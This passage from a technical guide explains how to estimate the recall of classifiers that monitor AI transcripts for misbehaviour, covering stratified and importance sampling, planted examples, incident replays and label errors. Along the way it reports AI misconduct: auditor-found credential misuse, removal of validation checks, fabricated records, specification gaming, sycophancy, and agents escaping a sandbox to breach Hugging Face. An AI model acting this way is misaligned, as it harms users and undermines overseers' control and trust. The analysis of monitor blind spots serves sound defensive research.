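Stratifying can help a great deal when positives are fairly common and the scores separate them well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that the Reserve Bank of Australia used to classify paragraphs from notes of its meetings with firms. Only about 7% of paragraphs scored above 0.9 for being about wages, so a random sample of 600 would include about 42 such paragraphs.

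The researchers simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs in ten score bands and compared labelling 600 paragraphs drawn at random with labelling 60 from each band. They repeated each procedure 1,000 times. True recall was 95.0%, and the estimates averaged 95.2% for random samples and 95.1% for stratified ones. The spread of the estimates was 0.034 for random samples and 0.014 for stratified ones.

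Gray and colleagues label these spreads as variances, but they must be standard deviations. With 42 positives and a recall of 95%, the standard deviation of a random-sample estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 42), which is 0.034. Stratifying therefore cut the variance by a factor of about six, so 600 stratified labels gave about the same precision as 3,500 random ones.

The running example's classifier would benefit less from stratifying, because its base rate is about 140 times lower and a fifth of its missed cases have low scores. In the Reserve Bank's data, spot checks suggested that paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about wages. The researchers built this pattern into the simulation, so it shows how much stratifying helps when low scores are reliable but doesn't test whether they are reliable.

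The paper's formula for a weighted F1 score averages the F1 scores of the bands, weighted by their size. Averaging recall in the same way would give a meaningless result. If the strata are score bands, the classifier flags every positive in the bands above its threshold and none in those below, so recall within each band is either 100% or 0%. In the running example, the weighted average would be 1.04%, which is the share of transcripts that the classifier flags. The weights have to be applied to the counts of positives before those counts are divided to give recall.

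### Importance sampling

Instead of dividing transcripts into a few strata, reviewers can give each transcript its own chance of selection based on its score. This is called importance sampling, and it works as follows:

1. Set each transcript's chance of selection in proportion to its score plus a small constant, so that even a score of zero leaves some chance.
2. Draw the sample and label it.
3. Give each sampled transcript a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, and calculate recall from the weighted counts.

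Pinterest has used a system of this kind daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε),

where the score comes from an existing safety model, the exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is the small constant. Posts without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they stay in the pool. A language model then labels the sampled posts. Using the scores in this way raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. The system estimates a base rate, not recall, but recall calculations need the same kind of weighted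 total of positives.

Dobi and colleagues also tested how strongly to favour high scores, in a simulated population of 300,000 posts with 10,000 draws:

- With γ = 0, which ignores the scores, 0.5% of the sampled posts were violations.
- With γ = 1, the share rose to 1.9% and the confidence interval became 46% narrower.
- With γ = 2, the interval narrowed by about another 15%.
- With γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1.

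The estimate got worse at γ = 4 because a few posts with tiny chances of selection had very large weights. The researchers measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. At γ = 4 it was only about 100, meaning that the 10,000 draws were about as informative as 100 equally weighted items.

The same problem arises easily in the running example. Suppose that near-threshold transcripts have scores of 0.5 and low-score ones have scores of 0.001, and that reviewers draw 10,000 unflagged transcripts in proportion to score. They would read about 9,550 near-threshold transcripts and only 450 low-score ones, each with a weight of about 2,100. About 99% of the time they would find no missed cases among the low-score transcripts and estimate recall at around 83%, but about 1% of the time they would find one and estimate it at about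 16%. The standard deviation of the estimated number of missed cases would be 205, twice that of a simple random sample.

If scores were accurate probabilities, the best selection probability would be proportional to the square root of the score, as in Neyman allocation. But few classifiers produce accurate probabilities for very rare behaviour. In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the probability of a violation rises much more steeply than the score, which explains why exponents of 1 to 2 worked better than the square root's exponent of one half. They advise choosing the smallest exponent that yields enough positives.

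Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores progressively worse at distinguishing violations from harmless posts. The average error of the estimate stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, because it depends on the weights and not on the number of positives in the sample. Reviewers therefore need to monitor the number of positives as well.

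### Scanners for benchmark flaws

Mohl and colleagues used stratified sampling and Horvitz-Thompson weights to estimate the recall of their AI scanners, in a study from July 2026. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw in test tasks:

- ground-truth access, where the model can obtain the answer without doing the task
- tool failure, where broken software or missing resources make the model fail
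- guessing vulnerability, where a model can pass by guessing
- answer-format ambiguity, where unclear instructions can cause the test to reject a correct answer

They ran each scanner on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then froze them and tested them on a second set, drawn from five benchmarks that included coding, cybersecurity and customer-service tasks.

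The researchers expected a random sample to contain too few positives, so they stratified by benchmark and by whether a scanner had flagged the transcript. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, where that many existed. They weighted each reviewed transcript by the size of its stratum divided by the number of transcripts reviewed in it. Five reviewers completed 742 reviews across the four kinds of flaw.

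This effort still fell well short of the goal of 100 verified positives. For ground-truth access, 333 reviews yielded 62 positives, and the other three flaws yielded 20 or fewer each. The table compares each scanner's weighted recall with the share of sampled positives it flagged, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Flaw | Positives found | GPT-5.4, unweighted | GPT-5.4, weighted | Sonnet 4.6, unweighted | Sonnet 4.6, weighted |
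|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access | 62 | 84% | 70% (58–84) | 52% | 42% (33–53) |
| Answer-format ambiguity | 20 | 70% | 25% (13–51) | 60% | 45% (27–70) |
| Guessing vulnerability | 19 | 95% | 93% (80–100) | 47% | 44% (29–64) |
| Tool failure | 10 | 90% | 74% (42–100) | 20% | 17% (0–46) |

Every unweighted figure is too high, because reviewers sampled a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. The difference is greatest for the GPT-5.4 answer-format scanner. It flagged 14 of the 20 sampled positives, or 70%, but its weighted recall is only 25%, so it probably misses most of these flaws. The six positives it missed came from thinly sampled strata, so each counts on average about seven times as much as one of the 14 it flagged.

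The weighted figures can depend on very few transcripts. For answer-format ambiguity, Sonnet flagged only two positives that GPT-5.4 missed, and the published figures imply that these two carry about 36% of the total weight. Without them, Sonnet's estimated recall would be about 14% instead of 45%. By Dobi and colleagues' measure, the 20 positives are worth no more than about nine equally weighted ones. Weighting can also change how scanners rank. GPT-5.4 looks better than Sonnet before weighting and worse afterwards, though the intervals overlap.

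Some of the study's other intervals are plainly too narrow. On the development transcripts, the GPT-5.4 guessing scanner flagged all ten positives that reviewers had found, and the paper reports 100% recall with an interval of 100% to 100%. Even if all ten had equal weight, they would support only a claim that recall is at least 74%.

Mohl and colleagues also tried combining the two models. Flagging a transcript when either model did raised weighted recall to 75% for ground-truth access and 61% for answer-format ambiguity, with false-positive rates of 20% and 13%. Averaging the two models' grades, rounding down, and flagging transcripts with a result of at least 2 lowered the false-positive rate to between 2% and 4%, but recall was only 10% to 52%.

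These estimates assume the reviewers' labels are correct, but the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them. The researchers also spent little effort optimising the scanners and describe the results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do.

### Capture-recapture on the scanner counts

The study's published counts also allow a test of capture-recapture, which estimates the number of positives from the overlap between two classifiers. Mohl and colleagues did not run this test. For ground-truth access, GPT-5.4 flagged 52 of the sampled positives and Sonnet flagged 32. Together they flagged 53 different positives, so 52 + 32 − 53 = 31 were flagged by both. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 52 × 32 / 31, or about 54 positives, but reviewers had found 62.

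| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Both | Formula's estimate | Positives reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access | 52 | 32 | 31 | 54 | 62 |
| Answer-format ambiguity | 14 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Guessing vulnerability | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| Tool failure | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The estimate is too low for all four flaws. Added together, the formula implies that between one and two positives escaped both models, whereas reviewers found 15. (The paper lists nine tool failures that both models missed, but its other counts for the 167 reviews leave room for only one.)

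For ground-truth access, the error is larger in the full set of transcripts than in the sample, because reviewers sampled fewer of the transcripts that neither model flagged. In the weighted figures, GPT-5.4 flags 70% of positives, Sonnet flags 42%, and at least one of them flags 75%, so about 37% are flagged by both. The formula would give a total only about 79% as large as the weighted total, and would put GPT-5.4's recall at 37 / 42, or 88%, instead of 70%.

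For answer-format ambiguity, weighting reverses the result. Both models flag about 9% of the positives, compared with the 11% expected if they were independent, so the formula would overestimate the number of positives by about a quarter. This reversal depends on the two heavily weighted transcripts that only Sonnet flagged, so it is weak evidence that the models tend to flag different cases.

A second classifier is more useful for defining strata. Suppose classifier B, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, processes the 989,605 transcripts that classifier A left unflagged in the running example. It flags about 9,950 of them, including 60 of the 100 missed cases. If reviewers treat these as one stratum and the rest as another, and divide 10,000 readings by Neyman allocation, the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed cases is 70, compared with 99 for a simple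 random sample. The estimate is valid even if A and B make highly correlated errors, because reviewers also read a sample of the transcripts that neither flagged. Such errors would only make B's flags less useful for finding what A missed.

The same labelled sample can provide an estimate of B's recall. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 near-threshold and 8,000 low-score transcripts, and found four missed cases near the threshold, each with a weight of 20, and none among the low scores. If B flags 240 of A's 400 true finds and three of the four missed cases, its estimated recall is (240 + 3 × 20) / 480, or 62.5%. The reviewers do not need to read any more transcripts, because the weights depend on how they drew the sample and not on which classifier they are testing.

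### Signals from users

Reviewers can also stratify by information other than a classifier's score. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. AI judges then examined whether the model's behaviour might be to blame. One user grew frustrated after waiting hours for work the model had promised to do in the background but could not do. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

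A twofold difference is useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour but barely improves estimates of recall. Suppose that a tenth of the unflagged transcripts in the running example show worsening sentiment, and that these are twice as likely to be missed cases. Even with the best allocation, stratifying by sentiment would reduce the variance of the estimated number of missed cases by only about 1%. Halving the variance would require that tenth to contain 80% of the missed cases, a rate 36 times as high as in the rest.

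User sentiment may still help where the classifier's scores do not, because users can become upset about behaviour the classifier does not recognise. It does not help with agent runs that have no user, and it may miss deception that users never notice, although Sheahan reports that the judges identified some problems users seemed unaware of.

### Adaptive sampling

Neyman allocation requires estimates of how many missed cases each stratum contains, which reviewers often don't have at the start. In adaptive sampling, they use the results of each round of reading to decide what to read next. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluations. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and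 a logistic classifier is a simple model that can convert them into a probability. Unlike finding valuable data, estimating recall requires a known chance of selection for every transcript in the pool.

Early results can also lead reviewers to allocate later readings badly. Suppose reviewers in the running example start with 1,000 near-threshold transcripts and 1,000 low-score ones. They would expect to find two missed cases in the near-threshold stratum, and about 98% of the time they would find none in the low-score stratum. If they then used zero as the low-score stratum's estimated share in the Neyman formula, it would assign no further readings to that stratum. In the low-recall world, where the low-score stratum holds 1,520 missed cases, the first 1,000 readings would still find none about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the reviewers would estimate recall at about 83% when the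 classifier finds only 20% of the positives.

A simple safeguard is to count half a find in any stratum that had none. In this example, more than 90% of the remaining readings would then go to the low-score stratum, close to its share of the unflagged set. A small pilot sample therefore doesn't provide enough evidence to sample the low-score stratum much less heavily than simple random sampling would. Estimates from earlier searches can provide that evidence, as long as the classifier and the monitored models have not changed much.

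When reviewers sample in several rounds, the chances of selection in later rounds depend on what earlier rounds found, so each round needs its own weights and its own estimate of the number of missed cases. Reviewers can then average these estimates in proportions fixed in advance, such as each round's planned share of the readings. If they choose the proportions after seeing the results, they will tend to overestimate recall. If they use the labels to retrain the classifier, they need a fresh sample to estimate its new recall, because it is likely to perform better on the transcripts it learned from.

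## Planted examples and recorded incidents

Sampling takes so much reading because positives are hard to find. A developer can avoid the search by supplying positives of its own, in four steps:

1. Collect transcripts that show the behaviour, and have a person confirm each one.
2. Place them among the real transcripts, in the same format.
3. Run the classifier and count how many of these planted examples it flags.
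4. Take that share as the estimate of recall, and leave the planted examples out of every other count.

If a classifier flags 90 of 100 planted examples, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. Confirming the 100 examples at five minutes each takes about eight hours, however rare the behaviour is. In the running example, finding 100 positives by random sampling would mean reading about 200,000 transcripts, which would take nearly 17,000 hours.

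Mixing the planted examples into real traffic, instead of running the classifier on them separately, tests the rest of the system too. In *Emergence World*, for example, the judge never examined some batches. A planted violation in one of them would have come back unflagged and exposed the fault.

### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar method for computer programs in 1972, now known as error seeding. An engineer adds known errors to a program, and testers then look for errors without knowing which ones the engineer added. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 others. If they found three-quarters of the other errors too, the program originally had 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them, and 10 remain. For transcripts, the formula is

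all natural positives = natural true finds / share of planted examples flagged.

In the running example, reviewers confirm 400 true finds. If the classifier flags 80 of 100 planted examples, the estimated total is 400 / 0.8 = 500, which matches the true total. The interval for the share of planted examples flagged is about 71% to 87%, so the total could be from about 460 to 560. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula again, with the planted examples as the marked fish. As before, reviewers must discard the false alarms before applying the formula.

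### When planted examples are easier to catch

Both estimates rest on one assumption, that the classifier is as likely to flag a planted example as a natural positive. This need only hold on average, but it fails easily when some kinds of misbehaviour are more obvious than others. Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of overt cases and 30% of subtle ones, and that a developer plants mostly overt cases:

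| | Recall | Share of planted examples | Share of natural positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overt** | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| **Subtle** | 30% | 20% | 70% |

Measured recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%, but true recall is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30% = 49.5%. The 32.5-point error equals the difference in the share of overt cases (50 points) multiplied by the difference in recall between the two types (65 points). It would disappear if the shares were equal or if the classifier had the same recall on both types.

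With 400 true finds, the classifier would have missed 408 of the 808 positives, but the developer would estimate 488 positives and 88 misses. Planting 1,000 examples instead of 100 would only narrow the interval to about 80% to 84%, still far from the true recall of about 50%.

If the developer knows the natural mix, it can correct the estimate by weighting the recall for each type by its share of that mix, as in the calculation of true recall above. The margin of error then depends mostly on the subtle cases. With 80 overt examples and 20 subtle ones, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. Neyman allocation gives a split of 17 overt and 83 subtle, which reduces the margin to about 8 points.

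The natural mix is usually unknown, and the mix among the true finds is a poor substitute because the classifier finds overt cases more easily. In this example, about 230 of the 400 true finds would be overt and 170 subtle. Weighting by those numbers gives a recall of 67%. A better method is to apply the seeding formula to each type separately:

- overt positives = 230 / 0.95 = 242
- subtle positives = 170 / 0.30 = 567

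The total is 809, so the estimated recall is 400 / 809, or 49.4%, which matches the true recall apart from rounding. This works only if reviewers sort the true finds into types and the planted examples of each type are as hard to detect as natural ones of that type.

Neither correction works for a type that nobody thought to plant. If the set also contains 1,000 positives of such a type and the classifier flags none of them, every count stays the same and the estimate is still 49.5%, but true recall is 400 / 1,808, or 22%. If the classifier does flag a few cases that fit none of the planted types, the developer should report them separately. Five such cases could mean that the set contains five of these positives or several hundred, because no planted example shows how often the classifier catches them.

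A random sample of unflagged transcripts can check the assumption that planted examples are as hard to detect as real ones, even if the sample is too small to measure recall well. If the classifier had missed only 88 cases, reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged transcripts would expect to find about one of them, and would find four or more only about 1% of the time. If it had missed 408, they would expect to find about four. Finding four would therefore be good evidence that the planted examples were too easy.

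### Sources of planted examples

People can write examples of the behaviours that worry a developer, including ones that have never occurred. These examples are often too easy to detect, because writers tend to state the misconduct plainly and leave out the hours of routine work that surround it in a real agent run. The problem gets worse if the same person writes both the examples and the classifier's prompt, since they will probably use the same words in each. If one of Blair and Maron's lawyers had written a planted document, they would probably have used the word "accident", which the real documents tended to avoid. Experts who deliberately write borderline cases can instead produce examples that are harder to detect than natural ones.

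Language models can generate thousands of examples cheaply, but these examples can make a classifier's recall look higher or lower than it is. A model asked for a transcript of an agent lying is likely to produce a typical lie, which a classifier built on a similar model may recognise easily. Other generated examples won't show the behaviour at all. If 10 of 100 examples don't show it and the classifier correctly leaves them unflagged, its measured recall can't exceed 90%.

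Generated positives seem to carry some of the information in real ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from FAR.AI, trained activation probes to detect spam and dishonesty using thousands of negative examples but very few positive ones. With 1 to 10 positives, using many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positives written by a language model could improve the probes about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding too many made the probes worse.

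That study concerns training, and a generated example that helps train a classifier may still be a poor test of its recall. But the result suggests that a developer with only ten real positives can train on generated examples and keep the real ones for testing. Mohl and colleagues similarly used synthetic cases to develop their scanners but not to score them.

Editing a real transcript keeps its length, formatting and irrelevant detail. Suppose a developer takes a harmless agent run and inserts a step in which the agent deletes a file without permission. If the agent later opens the same file, the contradiction may make the edit easier to detect. But one altered step among several hundred may be harder to detect than natural misconduct, which often leaves traces in later steps. The unedited original is a useful control, because a classifier that flags both versions is probably reacting to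 something other than the inserted behaviour.

Developers can also let a model continue from a real starting point instead of writing the misconduct themselves. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations and has different models continue them. For agent tasks, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool calls. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial and change the model's behaviour. The model's written reasoning may then mention a possible test, which would make the transcript differ from natural ones in a way that a classifier could detect.

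Evaluators can also use a variant of the monitored model with less safety training. Such a variant may misbehave often enough to supply many positives, and these come from a model's own behaviour rather than a writer's idea of it. But safety training probably removes overt misconduct first, because developers can detect and train against it most easily. Suppose 80% of the variant's positives are overt, and safety training eliminates 95% of the overt cases and half of the subtle ones. About 29% of the monitored model's positives would then be overt. With the recall figures used above, the classifier would catch 82% of the variant's positives and 49% of the monitored model's.

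In principle, weights can correct for this difference. Each transcript's weight would be the probability that the monitored model would produce it, divided by the probability that the variant would. But this weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so if the ratios in two 10,000-token transcripts differ by only 0.1% per token, one transcript will have about 22,000 times the weight of the other. A handful of long transcripts would then determine the whole estimate, as happens in importance sampling when selection follows the scores too closely.

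OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors to draw misconduct out of the monitored model. The auditors change the task and the environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI notes that it can also use such cases to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain these failures. The cases come from the monitored model, but the auditors choose the circumstances, so the mix of cases reflects what the auditors tried and which attempts succeeded.

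### AutoMonitor-Bench

Published results show how much recall can vary between types of misbehaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them positives. Each positive has a harmless counterpart for the same task. The examples cover three types of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. Yang and colleagues took these from existing datasets that already contained a good and a bad response to each request.
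- Sycophancy and bias are cases where a misleading hint, such as "I'm certain that the answer is D", changes a model's answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming means appearing to succeed at a task while violating its purpose. Yang and colleagues added cues to the tasks that made this tempting, and kept a response only if two reviewers agreed that it was gaming.

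The table gives recall (one minus the published miss rate) for four of the monitors, with a prompt that asked only for a verdict:

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 71% | 82% |

DeepSeek-V3 would have a recall of 93% on a test set made up of 80% safety violations and 20% sycophancy, and 73% if the proportions were reversed. The mix also affects comparisons between monitors. DeepSeek-V3 would lead GPT-4o mini by 38 percentage points on the first set but by only 6 on the second. A developer could not correct for the mix by using a fixed order of difficulty, because safety violations were the easiest type for DeepSeek-V3 and the hardest for GPT-4o mini.

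At the same settings, these monitors also had false-positive rates of 14% to 65%, depending on the monitor and the type, which is far too high for a search for rare behaviour. Even 14% would mean about 140,000 false alarms in the running example. Recall at a usable threshold would probably be much lower. The four monitors are older, relatively cheap models, so the figures are better evidence of variation between types than of what the best current monitors can do.

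Yang and colleagues acknowledge prioritising "verifiability over distributional naturalness" when they built the specification-gaming cases. When a model fails at an ordinary task, it is often unclear whether it was gaming the task or was incompetent, so they created situations where the difference was clear. They tested only sycophancy that follows an explicit hint, leaving out cases where a model infers what a user wants to hear. Both choices make the labels more reliable, but they may also make the positives easier to detect than natural ones. Most of the requests and responses range from tens to several thousand tokens, so they provide little evidence about misconduct spread over a very long agent run.

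A developer who trains and tests a classifier on the same kind of example can overestimate its recall on other kinds, as the benchmark's training experiments show. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to recognise insecure code. Its recall on other insecure code rose from 85% to nearly 100%, but its recall on specification gaming in code fell from 57% to 10%. Part of the fall came from the model flagging less overall, since its false-positive rate on the gaming tasks dropped from 47% to 1%. Even so, a test using only planted examples of insecure code would have put the model's recall at nearly 100%.

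### Replaying recorded incidents

Recorded incidents avoid some of these problems, because a real model misbehaved in the course of its work. But an incident enters the record only if someone notices it. Suppose people notice 60% of overt cases and 5% of subtle ones, and natural positives are again 30% overt and 70% subtle. About 84% of the recorded incidents would be overt. The classifier with recall of 95% on overt cases and 30% on subtle ones would catch 84% of all recorded incidents, compared with 49.5% of all natural positives.

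OpenAI checked its coding-agent monitor against a collection of recorded incidents that employees had reported. In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reader called these reports a low bar and asked how the company tests the monitor against attempts to avoid detection. Someone replied that a model would first have to plan such an attempt, and that monitors should currently be able to detect the planning in its written reasoning. That may be true of current models, but past reports can't confirm it.

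One way to use an incident is to rerun the same model in the same environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each step looks acceptable. It then reran the model in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity.

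OpenAI notes, however, that the model did not always repeat the original misconduct in reruns, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed environments. The number of positives is therefore unknown until someone reads the new runs, including the parts the monitor did not flag. Severity is also hard to judge. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out before it ran.

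Developers can instead run a new monitor on the original recording, so that the set of positives is fixed. OpenAI has done this with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into the online repository for AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. Diario TI reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the cybersecurity evaluations in which the incident began.

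Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of an incident in which agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later. In the replay, the new monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, which would have given people time to intervene before the breach.

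This is a success on a single incident. Even if the incident were a random draw from all serious incidents, catching it would show only that recall per incident is at least 5%, because a system with 5% recall would catch a single incident 5% of the time. Catching ten out of ten would raise the lower limit to 74%. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay mainly shows that the changes work on the failure that prompted them. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

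The replay doesn't show how much the monitors have improved either, since no misalignment monitors were running the first time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident had already concluded that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. It is also unclear whether future incidents would be as easy to detect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models had reduced safeguards, which may have made their misconduct more overt than it would have been with full safeguards.

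A fuller test would also replay recordings of similar evaluations in which no agent escaped. Agents in cybersecurity evaluations attack computer systems as part of their task, so a monitor that flagged every such run would pass a test that replayed only escapes.

### Threat images at airports

Airport security has long used planted examples. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag during ordinary screening. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and a message then explains that it was artificial. If the screener misses it, a message reports the miss. Supervisors can calculate each screener's recall on the projected images.

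Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined when these figures are good enough to judge individual screeners. They recommended combining many results for each person and using a large image library that represents the items screeners need to find. They also advised accounting for each image's difficulty, which depends on the item, its angle, any overlapping objects and the complexity of the bag. Otherwise a screener who happened to get easy images could appear better than a more skilled colleague.

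It is hard to check whether planted examples of the most serious threats are representative. Screeners find real guns and knives, so an airport can compare its projected images of weapons with the ones screeners noticed. Bombs in passengers' bags are so rare that an airport has almost nothing to compare its projected images of bombs with. Developers have the same difficulty with the rarest and most serious behaviours of AI systems.

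Planted images can also change how well people search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for target objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted images make threats seem more common, which may keep screeners alert. If so, the measured recall would not apply to screeners who work without planted images.

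A classifier's score for one transcript doesn't depend on how many others are positive if it scores each transcript separately, so it doesn't have this problem, but the people who review its flags might. In the running example, fewer than 4% of the flags are true positives. Planting a few examples among the flags could measure how often reviewers dismiss a genuine case and give them a reason to keep looking carefully.

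### Detecting faults and changes

Even unrealistic planted examples can reveal that a classifier has stopped working. Suppose a developer plants 20 overt cases a day, of which a working classifier flags 95% on average, and investigates whenever the classifier flags fewer than 16. A working classifier would trigger an investigation about once a year. If a faulty update cut its recall on these cases to 50%, the check would detect the problem on the first day more than 99% of the time. The planted cases don't need to resemble natural ones, as long as the fault affects them too.

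Random sampling would be much slower to reveal a drop in recall. At the example's elusion rate of about 1 in 10,000, reviewers reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts a day would find about one missed case every ten days. If recall on natural positives fell from 80% to 40%, they would find about one every three days, and it could take weeks to distinguish the increase from chance.

Planted examples also help to explain changes in the number of true positives. If a classifier finds 400 true positives one month and 200 the next, the behaviour may have become rarer or the classifier may have become worse. If the classifier still flags the same share of planted examples, a decline in the behaviour is more likely, though the behaviour may also have shifted towards a type that the planted examples don't cover.

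Planted examples are also efficient for comparing two versions of a classifier, because both can process the same examples. Suppose the old version flags 80 of 100 and the new one flags 90, catching 12 that the old one missed and missing 2 that it caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The new version is therefore probably better at cases of this kind, even if its recall on natural positives is well below 90%.

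Some evidence from a related problem suggests that rankings can carry over from tests to real use even when levels do not. OpenAI compared how models respond to warnings in the two settings. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test was looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test therefore misstated how often models misbehave, but models that did better on it still tended to do better in real use. However, this evidence is about the behaviour of models rather than the performance of classifiers, and the Qwen3-8B experiment shows that a classifier can improve greatly on one type of example while getting worse on another. A comparison of classifiers should therefore use several types of planted example and report the results for each type separately.

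Poor recall on planted examples is also more conclusive than good recall. If the planted examples are easier to catch than natural positives, recall on them is an upper limit on natural recall. A classifier that flags only 30 of 100 overt planted examples needs more work, and its developer can learn this without reading any unflagged transcripts.

Planted examples lose their value as a test once developers use the missed ones to improve the classifier, just as a labelled sample does once they retrain on it. A developer could rewrite the prompt until the classifier flags all 100 planted examples, while recall on natural positives hardly changes. The developer therefore needs to keep a separate set only for testing, and to replace any examples in it that influence a later version of the classifier.

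## Errors in the reference labels

Every method of estimating recall depends on someone deciding which transcripts are positives, and any mistakes that person makes carry over into the estimate. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't correct the labels.

A reader can make two kinds of error. The reader's catch rate is the share of positives that he or she recognises, and the reader's false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that he or she labels as positives. The catch rate may differ between flagged and unflagged transcripts, so write s₁ for flagged ones and s₀ for unflagged ones, and h for the false-positive rate. If readers labelled every transcript, they would calculate

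recall = (s₁ × TP + h × FP) / (s₁ × TP + h × FP + s₀ × FN + h × TN).

The table applies this to the running example, where true recall is 80%.

| Reader | True finds counted | Missed cases counted | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Is wrong on 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts | 410 | 1,090 | 27% |
| Catches 80% of positives in both sets | 320 | 80 | 80% |
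| Catches 95% of flagged positives and 30% of unflagged ones | 380 | 30 | 93% |

Even a tiny false-positive rate greatly inflates the estimated number of missed cases, because the unflagged set contains almost 10,000 harmless transcripts for every missed case. A reader who mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts would add about 990 false missed cases to the 100 real ones. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, this reader would report about 11 missed cases, ten of them false. To add no more than ten false cases over the whole unflagged set, a reader could mislabel only about 1 in 100,000 harmless transcripts.

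Overlooked positives don't bias the estimate if the reader overlooks the same share in both sets, because the share cancels. Otherwise, the estimated ratio of true finds to missed cases is the true ratio multiplied by s₁ / s₀. In the table's last row, this turns a ratio of 4 to 1 (80% recall) into 12.7 to 1 (93% recall). As noted earlier, a low catch rate also weakens any lower bound on recall.

### Why readers miss more among unflagged transcripts

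People tend to overlook rare things, and in the running example positives are much rarer among unflagged transcripts (1 in 10,000) than among flagged ones (1 in 26). Wolfe and colleagues found their large rise in misses when targets appeared in 1% of pictures, which is still a hundred times the elusion rate here. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of rarer targets, 78 illegal items in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If readers caught 92% of flagged positives and 27% of unflagged ones, they would estimate a recall of 93% when the true recall is 80%.

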